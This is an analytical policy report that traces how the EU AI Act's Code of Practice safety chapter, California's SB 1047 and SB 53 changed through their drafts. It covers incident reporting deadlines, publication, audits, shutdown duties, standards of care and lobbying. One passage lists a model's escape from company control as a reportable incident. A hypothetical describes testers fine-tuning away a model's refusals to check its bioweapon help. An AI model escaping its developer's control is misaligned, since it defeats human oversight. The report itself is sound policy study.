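The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the first two drafts set no specific deadline. The third draft adopted a tiered timetable from the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the final version kept it. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape from the company's control. It has ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

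The last round of edits relaxed one part of this timetable and extended the reporting duty elsewhere. In March the ten-day limit covered "grave harm to a person's physical integrity", but in July it covered only deaths, so serious injuries that a person survives now fall under the fifteen-day limit. Samwald and colleagues also extended the rule on suspected causes. A company must now report an infrastructure failure or a security breach if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model contributed to it. In the March draft, suspicion triggered reporting only for harm to people, rights, property and the environment.

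| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First incident report | Without undue delay | Without undue delay, relative to seriousness | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Incident records kept for | No period given | 12 months | 36 months | 5 years |
| Near misses | Report | Reporting encouraged | Include known ones in the incident report | Include relevant patterns in the incident report |
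| Routine reassessment | Every six months | Every six months | Only after a material change | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Safety report reaches the AI Office | Before release | By release | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later |

The rules on near misses are the only part of incident reporting that became clearly weaker. The November draft would have required a company to report an attack it stopped at the last moment. The final July version requires a company to report a near miss only if an actual incident follows, although a near miss can still oblige it to update its safety report.

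### What the public sees, and when the AI Office sees it

The publication requirement was weakened more than any other provision traced here. The first draft required signatories to publish both their safety framework and their report on each model, with redactions. The second draft let them instead publish a model card or system card, the summary developers commonly release with a model. Providers had complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act.

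In March the drafters added the condition that companies would publish only "where necessary" to assess and mitigate systemic risk. They said they made the change "to better align with the AI Act", and noted in the same passage that publication was already common practice in the industry.

The final text keeps the condition but requires companies to publish only summaries, and it drops the requirement for models that count as similarly safe. Earlier drafts let a company withhold sensitive commercial information only if disclosure would harm the company out of proportion to the benefit for society. The July text removes that test, so a company can withhold the information to protect it.

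The AI Office still receives the full documents, but later than the drafters first planned. Under the November draft, companies were to send their report on a model before deciding to release it. Providers worried that this implied a need for approval, so the December draft made the report due at release and encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The final version drops that encouragement and lets a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once.

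The deleted clause most relevant to a developer that has found its own model dangerous attracted little attention. Under the first draft, signatories were to notify the AI Office if they had "strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise". The December draft mentioned such notices in a general sentence but set no rule for them, and by March they were gone. A company that makes an alarming discovery midway through training would now normally report it only when it releases the model, and may never have to report it if it doesn't release the model.

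### How sixteen commitments became ten

The number of safety commitments fell from sixteen in the March draft to ten in the final July version, mostly from reorganising commitments rather than removing them.

| March commitment | Place in the final text | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment throughout the model's life | Commitment 1, on the safety framework | Merged |
| Adequacy assessments | Commitment 1 | Merged, with one important part removed |
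| Independent external assessors | An appendix, plus the reporting rules | Moved, and still required |
| Notifications to the AI Office | Commitments 1 and 7 | Divided between them |
| Documentation and public transparency | Commitment 10 | Two commitments combined |
| No retaliation against workers | An example under Commitment 8 | No longer a commitment |

The final text dropped a separate promise in the third draft that signatories would not retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. Not retaliating is now one of seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture, and a company could presumably show such a culture through the other six. The EU's whistleblower directive still applies, but the drafters had written the separate promise partly because the directive does not cover companies with fewer than 50 employees.

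The chairs acknowledged that current legal protections for whistleblowers were limited, and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel that accepts anonymous messages. Their statement accompanies the text on *Safety & Security Chapter*, a page run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

The final Code also drops the March draft's requirement to assess each planned model, a deletion that is easy to miss because it was part of a merger of provisions. Companies would have had to complete the assessment within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that the model would cross the systemic-risk threshold. It had to forecast the model's capabilities, list the planned mitigations and identify risks that might arise during development. If those risks were significant, the company had to keep updating the assessment during training, and the AI Office received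 a copy. The final Code still requires a safety framework by the same deadline, but a framework is a general policy, so the AI Office learns less about a particular model while a developer is training it or using it internally.

The provisions on sharing safety methods, which never had a commitment of their own, lost their force by the final version. In November, signatories were to "strive" to make their best safety evaluations and tools widely accessible, and in March they still had to use best efforts to tell the AI Office what they had shared and with whom. In the final version, one recital has signatories "recognise the advantages" of sharing and a neighbouring one encourages them to advance the state of the art in safety, but neither creates a duty. The practical loss is probably modest, since a promise to strive would have been hard to enforce, but smaller developers stood to gain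 most from shared tools.

### What became firmer

One of the first draft's most permissive clauses let a company define conditions under which it could proceed with a model it would otherwise have stopped, and one suggested route was "a cost-benefit analysis". In principle, a developer could have accepted an intolerable risk because the expected profits or social benefits were large. The second draft, which followed within five weeks, removed that route and required the company to show that it had brought the risk below the unacceptable level.

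The final text states more directly that a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add mitigations and assess the model again. This duty governs what a developer does when it finds its model dangerous, and in that situation it matters more than anything removed from the final Code. Its weakness is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. In December the drafters wanted risk levels to be comparable across companies where possible, but they dropped this in March because it conflicted with the flexibility they were giving signatories.

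The final version, in July, restored two checks that the third draft had removed in March. One is the six-monthly update for a company's most capable models, which is not required if the model has not changed, if a more capable one is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe. The other is a review of whether the company has followed its own framework, which many stakeholders, especially providers, had called paperwork. The final version requires the company to record every case in which it did not follow the framework and the reasons, but the company does not have to send the review to the AI Office automatically.

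The final copyright chapter strengthened some of the commitments in earlier drafts. The March draft asked for "best efforts" to respect machine-readable opt-outs other than robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated crawlers what they may collect. The final text commits signatories to identify and comply with them. A promise of reasonable efforts to limit infringing output became a commitment to put technical safeguards in place. However, the final version omits the December draft's measure on checking third-party datasets. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* nonetheless describes the copyright measures as consistent with the previous draft, which is a fair summary of their subject matter.

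### Did the drafts go beyond the Act?

Companies with a stake in the result argued from the start that the Code was creating law. They said a code written by appointed experts should explain the duties that legislators had agreed and add nothing to them. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), a law firm's overview, also found that the first draft introduced obligations not included in the Act.

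The argument is weakest on incident reporting, because Article 55 already requires reports and the Code only sets specific time limits for "undue delay". It is strongest on publication, because the Act requires providers to give information to the AI Office and to downstream companies, but no article requires them to publish their risk assessments. The drafters in effect conceded this in March when they made publication conditional.

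The AI Act offers some support for requiring outside evaluation. Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who must do it, and a recital refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. In December the drafters cited that recital as support for requiring outside evaluators in some cases, but a company could cite the same words to defend doing all the testing itself. The drafters' reading seems reasonable, since there would be little reason to mention external testing if it were never appropriate. But the recital does not obviously support the later texts' broad default of requiring outside evaluation.

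Signing the Code is voluntary, which is the usual reply to the objection but only partly answers it. If regulators treat the Code as the normal way to comply, a company that doesn't sign has to persuade them, at its own expense, that its method is just as good.

In July, members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that late changes had removed public transparency and weakened the rules on assessing and mitigating risk. The texts mostly support their complaint about transparency, although the decisive condition dates from March. The evidence on risk assessment is more mixed, because the final round removed the early assessment of individual models but restored the six-monthly updates and the search for fundamental-rights risks.

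The changes to what a safety framework must contain support their complaint better. The March draft called for mitigations to be described "to the greatest level of detail possible", along with the ways they could foreseeably fail. The July text calls for a "high-level description". Paul, Weiss also found that detail on the frameworks had been "stripped back" in favour of general principles, leaving a lack of clarity.

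In their July statement, the chairs cited "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not explain the individual edits. They said the chapter's requirements assume that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. The chairs feared that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced models. They also wanted a review of the Code about every two years and a staff of 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

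### The lobbying investigation

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that monitor corporate influence, published an investigation of the drafting based on lobbying papers and interviews with people involved. Their main finding was that model providers had better access than civil society groups. Providers, including the large US companies, had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups mostly took part in very large online meetings where they could submit questions and vote for other people's. The two campaign groups concluded that large technology companies had used their access to weaken the Code.

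Official documents support the part about access. The second and third drafts list provider workshops among the key features of the process. In a March 2025 notice, after two rounds of feedback had ended, the European Commission offered further workshops to providers and member states and said that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society and downstream industry to additional ones.

Influence is harder to prove, because the participants interviewed may remember selectively and the two groups campaign against corporate lobbying. Their investigation also came out more than two months before the final text, so it cannot show why the July edits were made. The separate workshops had an innocent purpose too, since the drafters needed providers to tell them whether their measures were technically workable.

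The drafters' boxes are better evidence on particular edits. In them, the drafters attribute the later due date for safety reports, the looser publication rule and December's narrower testing duty to objections from providers. They do not name individual companies, so the boxes don't show whether a submission from Google or Meta, for example, led to a given edit. The boxes also record changes that went against providers. The testing duty widened again in March despite continued complaints that there were too few evaluators, and the period for keeping incident records tripled because respondents had found 12 months too short. Providers clearly influenced the text, most successfully on public disclosure and on anything that resembled prior approval.

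### Who signed

The Commission and the board of member-state representatives judged the Code adequate on August 1, 2025. By then 26 companies had signed the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European start-ups whose interests had figured in the argument over the three-country paper of 2023, also signed. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

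Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. By July the drafters had already made publication conditional, removed the indicators and made clear that outside evaluators could not block a release, so further concessions of that kind might not have persuaded Meta.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected to the rest of the Code as harmful to innovation and to the copyright rules as overreach. For xAI, at least, the chapter on catastrophic risk was the easiest part to accept. The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list.

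Article 55 applies whether or not a company signed the Code. Meta must assess and mitigate the systemic risks of any model above the threshold that it places on the EU market, and xAI must meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Each must find its own way to show the AI Office that it complies.

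## California's SB 1047, amended and then vetoed in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a catastrophe. That ban survived every round of amendments, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047. Wiener introduced the bill in February as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The Senate passed an amended version in May by 32 votes to 1. After more changes in the Assembly, the final wording passed in late August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Tech Policy Press. The Legislature then sent the governor the enrolled text, the *Safe and Secure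 Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The Assembly's June changes probably mattered as much as the August amendments, which are the best known.

### Which models the bill covered

The February bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. It set no minimum training cost. If better training methods let a company match the best models of 2024 with a tenth of the compute, the performance clause would still have required it to comply. The Senate kept this clause.

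The Assembly removed it on June 5 and added a second condition, that the training compute must have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, the change should have made clear that smaller models were exempt, but supporters of regulation argued that it weakened the bill's intent and longevity.

SB 1047's cost threshold would have risen with inflation, while computing tends to get cheaper, so a training run that cost $100 million one year could have fallen outside the law if repeated a few years later. The enrolled text required a state agency to update the compute threshold every year from 2027, but only the legislature could lower the cost threshold.

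The rules on fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, became stricter in June and looser in August. Under the February text, a model derived from someone else's was exempt from the main duties regardless of how much compute was used to adapt it. The June 5 text treated such a model as new once fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute. Later that month, an Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In August, the legislature added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

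If 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million, fine-tuning at the compute threshold would cost $30 million, so the $10 million floor would have excluded nobody at first. It would have mattered later if compute became cheaper or the agency lowered its threshold. The floor made the enrolled bill narrower than the July text, but the bill still covered more than the February version, because a company that spent $40 million retraining another developer's model would now have had duties of its own.

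The August edit also seems to have left a gap. The enrolled text extended many of the original developer's duties to "covered model derivatives", but a lightly fine-tuned copy now counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excluded a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards. The gap was probably a drafting error, and the developer still had to account for such tampering in its safety tests.

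### Duties before training and before release

| | Introduced, February | Passed by the Senate, May | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million, or fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP costing over $10 million |
| Safety finding before training | Developer must decide whether it can make one | Optional, and earns an exemption | No exemption |
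| Training despite an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No express ban |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | Banned, as is most internal use |
| Shutdown capability | All copies in a person's custody or control | All copies in a person's custody or control | Models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |

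Under the February bill, a developer would first determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its planned model would have a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to cause at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or through autonomous criminal conduct. A developer that could exclude this possibility would certify that it had done so and be exempt from most of the bill's requirements. Any other developer would need cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol".

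The California Legislature's April 16 text made the initial finding optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". It also protected developers that made an honest mistake, if they reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until they complied with the full duties. The Senate passed the bill with the "reasonably exclude" wording intact, as Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* confirms.

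In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption, so a developer could no longer avoid the main duties by certifying the safety of a model it had not yet trained. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), describes the amendments as clarifying and strengthening the bill, and this one did strengthen it.

The same June rewrite apparently removed the ban on starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The ban no longer appears in the committee's summary or in the enrolled text, which required only reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk. A training ban would have been hard to apply, because nobody can test a model before it exists, but it was the only clause in any version that could have stopped a dangerous project at the start.

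The ban on release became wider. The February version applied to "commercial, public, or widespread use". Before the August amendments, the law firm Foley & Lardner noted that the bill did not mention private use, which left companies with in-house models unsure of their position. The enrolled text covered any use beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. A developer would have broken the law by using a dangerous model to write its own software, even if it never released the model.

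The audit provisions also grew. The February bill mentioned third-party audits only as one way to monitor a safety framework. The June committee version would have required a certificate from an accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028. The enrolled text required annual audits starting in 2026, but no longer made release depend on the auditor's approval.

### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

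In June, the bill's main standard changed from reasonably excluding a danger to giving "reasonable assurance" against it. In August, it changed again to taking "reasonable care". The August change could decide the outcome for a developer whose safety tests are inconclusive.

Suppose a developer hires biologists to test whether its new model could help someone make a pathogen. The model refuses at first, but after the testers fine-tune away the refusals, it gives correct advice on some difficult steps and wrong advice on others. The biologists disagree about whether a novice could succeed with it. The tests leave open whether the model can help make a weapon.

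This developer clearly could not "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Under the February and May versions of the bill, it would therefore have lost the exemption and been subject to the full set of duties.

The reasonable assurance standard concerned the model's safety. The developer's safety framework had to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk. The June 5 text specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", so a remote doubt would not have mattered. But a developer whose own experts were divided could hardly have claimed reasonable assurance. It would have needed more tests or stronger safeguards, and even a conscientious company might have fallen short.

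Reasonable care depends on the developer's conduct. The enrolled text listed four considerations: the quality of the developer's safety framework, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the framework compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. A developer might have met this standard while the biologists still disagreed, if it had brought in more experts, added filters, restricted access and recorded its reasoning. It would probably have failed if it had tested for only an afternoon, even if its model turned out to be harmless.

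The August amendment's change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care meant that unresolved doubt no longer counted against a developer that responded to it as a careful company would. Tests in this field are often inconclusive, so this was a real loss of protection. The comparison with other developers could have weakened the standard further if the whole industry was lax, although the bill made none of the four considerations conclusive.

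The release ban did not depend on either standard. However careful a developer had been, it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so in the case where experts were divided, a court would have had to weigh a small or unknown probability against an enormous harm. If the tests had instead confirmed that the model gave effective help with weapons, and no safeguard could prevent it, the ban would have applied under both the June and enrolled texts.

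Reasonable care was already a familiar standard in California law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cited the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The amended SB 1047 added to that rule by tying the duty to a published framework and an annual audit. It also let the attorney general go to court before anyone was hurt, whereas an ordinary negligence claim requires an injured person.

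### What else the August amendments removed

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the fullest account of the August amendments. Nathan Calvin, who wrote it, was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, so he had reason to present the changes favourably. His descriptions mostly match the enrolled text.

The February bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to write safety guidance, review developers' annual certifications, publish anonymised incident reports and advise the attorney general on possible violations. Later amendments removed the division, which Calvin attributes to stakeholders' worries about institutional overhead. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, would instead have updated the compute threshold, issued safety guidance and regulated auditors. The amended bill kept a supervisory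 Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine, with seats for experts on weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The main loss was a permanent specialist staff to read what developers submitted. Developers' compliance statements would have gone to the attorney general's office, which has many other responsibilities.

**Perjury.** The earlier text would have required developers to certify certain findings under penalty of perjury. The amendments replaced the certifications with unsworn statements, still signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so engineers who misjudged a risk in good faith would not have committed it. Removing the penalty took away one personal deterrent for executives tempted to sign statements they knew to be false. Calvin notes that existing law on submitting false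 documents to public agencies would still have applied.

The June version of SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a civil penalty for any violation, up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The August amendments limited penalties to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A company that never wrote a safety framework would therefore have paid no civil penalty unless harm or imminent danger followed. The enrolled bill also based the percentages on the cost of training compute alone, so a developer that had spent $200 million on compute would have faced at most $20 million for a first violation.

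Injunctions, by contrast, became available in more circumstances. The February bill allowed them, including orders to delete a model, only in response to harm or imminent risk. The enrolled text dropped that condition, along with the explicit references to deletion and shutdown. Calvin points out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which he calls a high but reachable bar. For a developer about to release a dangerous model, an injunction matters more than a fine because it can stop the release. It is therefore misleading to say that the August amendments ended enforcement before harm.

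SB 1047 originally required developers to name the specific tests they would use, and the results that would count as sufficient, before training began. The enrolled text required only a testing procedure at that stage. Developers would then have to record the actual tests and results before using or releasing the model, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Calvin justified the change on the grounds that testing is iterative. That is true, and tests chosen a year in advance may suit the finished model poorly. But the amendment also removed a safeguard against companies later picking tests that their models happen to pass.

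### What the August amendments added

The most important addition was a requirement that developers publish their safety frameworks and audit reports. Earlier versions required them to send their full frameworks to the Frontier Model Division, which would publish summarised findings from developers' annual reports. Under the enrolled text, developers could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the attorney general could demand the unredacted versions. The change would have given outsiders much more information, but the state would have had to request full documents that it would have received automatically under earlier versions. Over the following year, the EU's drafters moved away from publication.

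The amended bill would also have required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding regulations to ensure the integrity and independence of audits, instead of the guidance that the Frontier Model Division could have issued. Developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors, so without outside rules they could have looked for lenient ones.

The attorney general could also seek civil penalties, capped at $10 million in total for related violations, against an auditor that knowingly made a material misstatement in its report. The enrolled text cites the wrong paragraph for this offence, but a neighbouring clause on intentional and reckless violations would probably have covered it.

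Two smaller additions widened what the state could act on or reveal. The bill already excluded harms from publicly accessible information. Calvin explains that the new wording limited this exclusion to information an ordinary person could reasonably find, so it would not cover a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a usable weapon recipe. The labour commissioner, as well as the attorney general, could now publish redacted whistleblower complaints.

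The enrolled text also protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even one below the thresholds and even if their employer had broken no law. The February bill had protected only employees who reported non-compliance.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best-documented source of the August changes. On July 23, it sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter headed "support if amended" that listed its requests in detail (Anthropic, 2024).

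| Anthropic's request in July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Make the quality of a safety framework relevant to reasonable care | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted framework instead of filing it with the state | Adopted, with full access for the attorney general |
| Remove perjury and the rule on uniform prices | Adopted |
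| Set a fine-tuning floor of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, alongside the compute threshold |
| Before harm, act only on missing or false frameworks and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted for penalties, not for injunctions |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Still 72 hours |
| Remove cloud providers' duty to identify large customers | Duty kept |
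| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Category kept |

Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety framework had taken months to write, and applying it to a first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models might therefore order the wrong measures. Anthropic proposed that developers write and publish their own frameworks, and that the law hold them liable if a poor one led to a catastrophe.

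This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one for waiting until harm has happened. Anthropic wrote that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril". In a mass-casualty attack, most of the harm would fall on other people, and the damage could exceed what the company could pay. Liability deters a company less when it expects to be bankrupt or does not believe the event will happen.

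In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the compliance burden. It still worried that auditors might have to judge vague duties such as "reasonable care", and that the attorney general could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred. It also acknowledged that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval.

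Anthropic probably influenced the final text, given its overlap with the July list. The overlap doesn't show that Anthropic alone caused each change, because Calvin credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers and rarely says who asked for what.

### Start-ups, open-source developers and academics

Some of the changes responded to concerns from people who would never train a frontier model. Calvin attributes the removal of the uniform-pricing rule to feedback from start-ups and larger companies. He links the $10 million floor to the open-source community. He cites the needs of open-source and academic researchers in explaining the transfer of CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, to the University of California.

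Investors said the bill would hurt start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, wrote to Wiener on August 2 that it would hinder innovation and investment and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry. That criticism fitted the February and May texts better than the one then before the Assembly. Those earlier versions could have covered a start-up that cheaply trained a model matching the best performance of 2024. From June, the bill covered a start-up only if it spent more than $100 million on compute or retrained a covered model at very large scale. The bill could still have affected start-ups indirectly, such as through higher prices or later releases from the large developers whose models they use.

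The open-source argument was more serious. A developer that releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone download, run and alter the model. The developer cannot take back those copies or stop people from removing their safeguards. The February definition of "full shutdown" covered all copies and derivatives within "a person's" custody or control, and critics feared that no open release could comply. The enrolled text limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controls. It also excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin explains that the original developer would not be responsible if an attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily.

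Better drafting could not have resolved the disagreement over open models. A company considering whether to release the weights of a very large model still had to consider what others might do with them, and might decide not to release them at all. Supporters of open models saw this as a threat to research and competition, while supporters of the bill wanted to require caution before release because nobody can recall a released model.

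Some members of Congress remained opposed after the amendments. In an August 19 letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

### Objections that misdescribed the bill

The Brookings Institution, a think tank, found that some objections misdescribed the bill's text. The Assembly's privacy committee had made the same complaint in June, writing that the bill neither created a licensing regime nor banned models above a certain size, and that downloaded open models would not contain an "immutable kill switch". All three corrections were accurate for both the June text and the enrolled bill.

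Some misunderstandings probably came from how often the text changed. A critic who objected in August to the lack of a cost threshold was describing the bill as it had stood in May. Supporters could also overstate their case. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, in the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, said that under the amended bill no one would have to "prove" anything. That fairly describes the reasonable care standard, but it understates the annual audit, in which a developer would have had to show an outsider how it complied.

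The sponsors maintained that the amended bill would still be effective. Calvin wrote that the new limit on penalties narrowed liability "in a manner that still protects public safety". The enrolled text largely supports that view, because it kept the release ban, the safety frameworks, the shutdown capability and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and strengthened the audits. But his description leaves out the change in the standard of care and the loss of penalties for breaches of duty that had no immediate consequences.

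### The veto

Newsom (2024) rejected much of the industry's case in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, called for safety protocols and clear, enforceable consequences, and thought a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He objected to how the bill selected models, its failure to account for how people use them, and the evidence behind it.

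Newsom argued first that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. This is a weakness of compute thresholds. Apart from its whistleblower protections, the bill would not have covered a model trained on biological data for $5 million, whatever the model could do. But the legislature had made this weakness worse by removing the similar-performance clause and adding the $100 million test, changes that reassured smaller developers. The natural remedy would be a broader bill, which is hard to reconcile with the concern about curtailing innovation that Newsom raised in the same passage.

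Newsom also complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument about the AI Act the year before. The argument has the same weakness here, because people can misuse an ordinary chatbot without any high-risk application. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi objected that no one can enforce limits on use once an unsafe model exists.

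The remark about basic functions is also misleading about the enrolled text. A shop using a covered model to write product descriptions would have had no duties under the bill. The developer would have had duties, and what it could release would have depended on the risk of catastrophe, not on whether the model performed simple tasks.

Newsom's remaining objection was that the rules needed to adapt and to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities. The enrolled text was more adaptable than he implied, although its cost thresholds were rigid. It would have required developers to write their own frameworks and review them every year, a state agency to update the compute threshold, and everyone to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that Newsom cited as an example of evidence-based work.

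Newsom's argument about evidence was stronger. Nobody had shown that serious danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP or $100 million, and the privacy committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But requiring proof about such models before acting comes close to waiting, which Newsom said California could not do.

None of the August concessions addressed the governor's stated reasons for the veto. He did not mention the standard of care, perjury, the abolished division or the timing of penalties. Those changes helped win qualified approval from Anthropic, but his stated objection was to a design the bill had used since February. He may have had other reasons, but his veto message is poor evidence that a weaker version of the same bill would have become law.

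Courthouse News reported that Wiener called the veto a setback for those who believe AI developers need oversight. His next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. In its 2025 endorsement, Anthropic contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That phrase fits the February text better than the enrolled one, which left the details of a safety framework up to each company, as Anthropic had told Newsom a year earlier.

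## California's SB 53, from expansion to the signed law of 2025

SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's second frontier AI bill, began in early 2025 with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Amendments in July added safety duties for frontier developers, and further amendments between late August and September 5 removed several of the strongest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

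The Senate passed the early version on May 28 by 37 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). On September 13 it accepted the Assembly's version by 29 votes to 8. Opposition grew even though the bill had shrunk since July, probably because it still required far more of developers than the version senators had passed in May.

### The expert report behind the bill

After his veto, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's final report came out in June 2025 and did not endorse any particular bill.

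The group drew on cases from other industries, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length in its July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*. Tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, and the group saw this as a reason to open up AI developers' internal risk research. Energy companies had run simulations that predicted severe and possibly irreversible harm, and outside assessment of that evidence could have led to better policy. The group called third-party risk assessment "essential", because developers can only disclose what they know and do not fully understand their own models.

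The table compares the group's main recommendations with the bill at its strongest, on July 17, and with the law Newsom signed.

| Subject | Working group | Bill on July 17 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Third-party assessment | Annual audits from 2030 | Developers describe their use of third parties |
| Coverage | Compute as a first filter, with caution about tests of company size | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in annual revenue | Basic duties over 10²⁶ FLOP, full duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million |
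| Keeping the scope current | A way to change both the numbers and the measures | Attorney general can rewrite the definition | State department advises the legislature |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Both | Both, for fewer kinds of incident |
| Risks from internal use | Oversight of internal testing | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |
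| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of risks that break no law | Employees, and others who work on catastrophic risk | Employees in safety roles |

The signed law includes narrower versions of the recommendations on disclosure and incident reporting. It mostly leaves out the recommendation on outside assessment, since a developer could presumably comply by writing that it uses no third parties.

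### How the bill grew in July

Wiener's amendments of July 8 added the core of the eventual law. Developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a safety framework (then called a "safety and security protocol"), publish a report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The original whistleblower protections stayed in the bill, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes.

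On July 16 the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill again, with Wiener's agreement. Developers would have to publish the capability thresholds they used to decide that a model was dangerous, and tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed one. The committee pointed out that companies already used such thresholds. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was close enough to its cyberattack threshold to trigger an early warning, and OpenAI had reported that some of its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Outside experts can test a model against a published threshold and check the developer's account.

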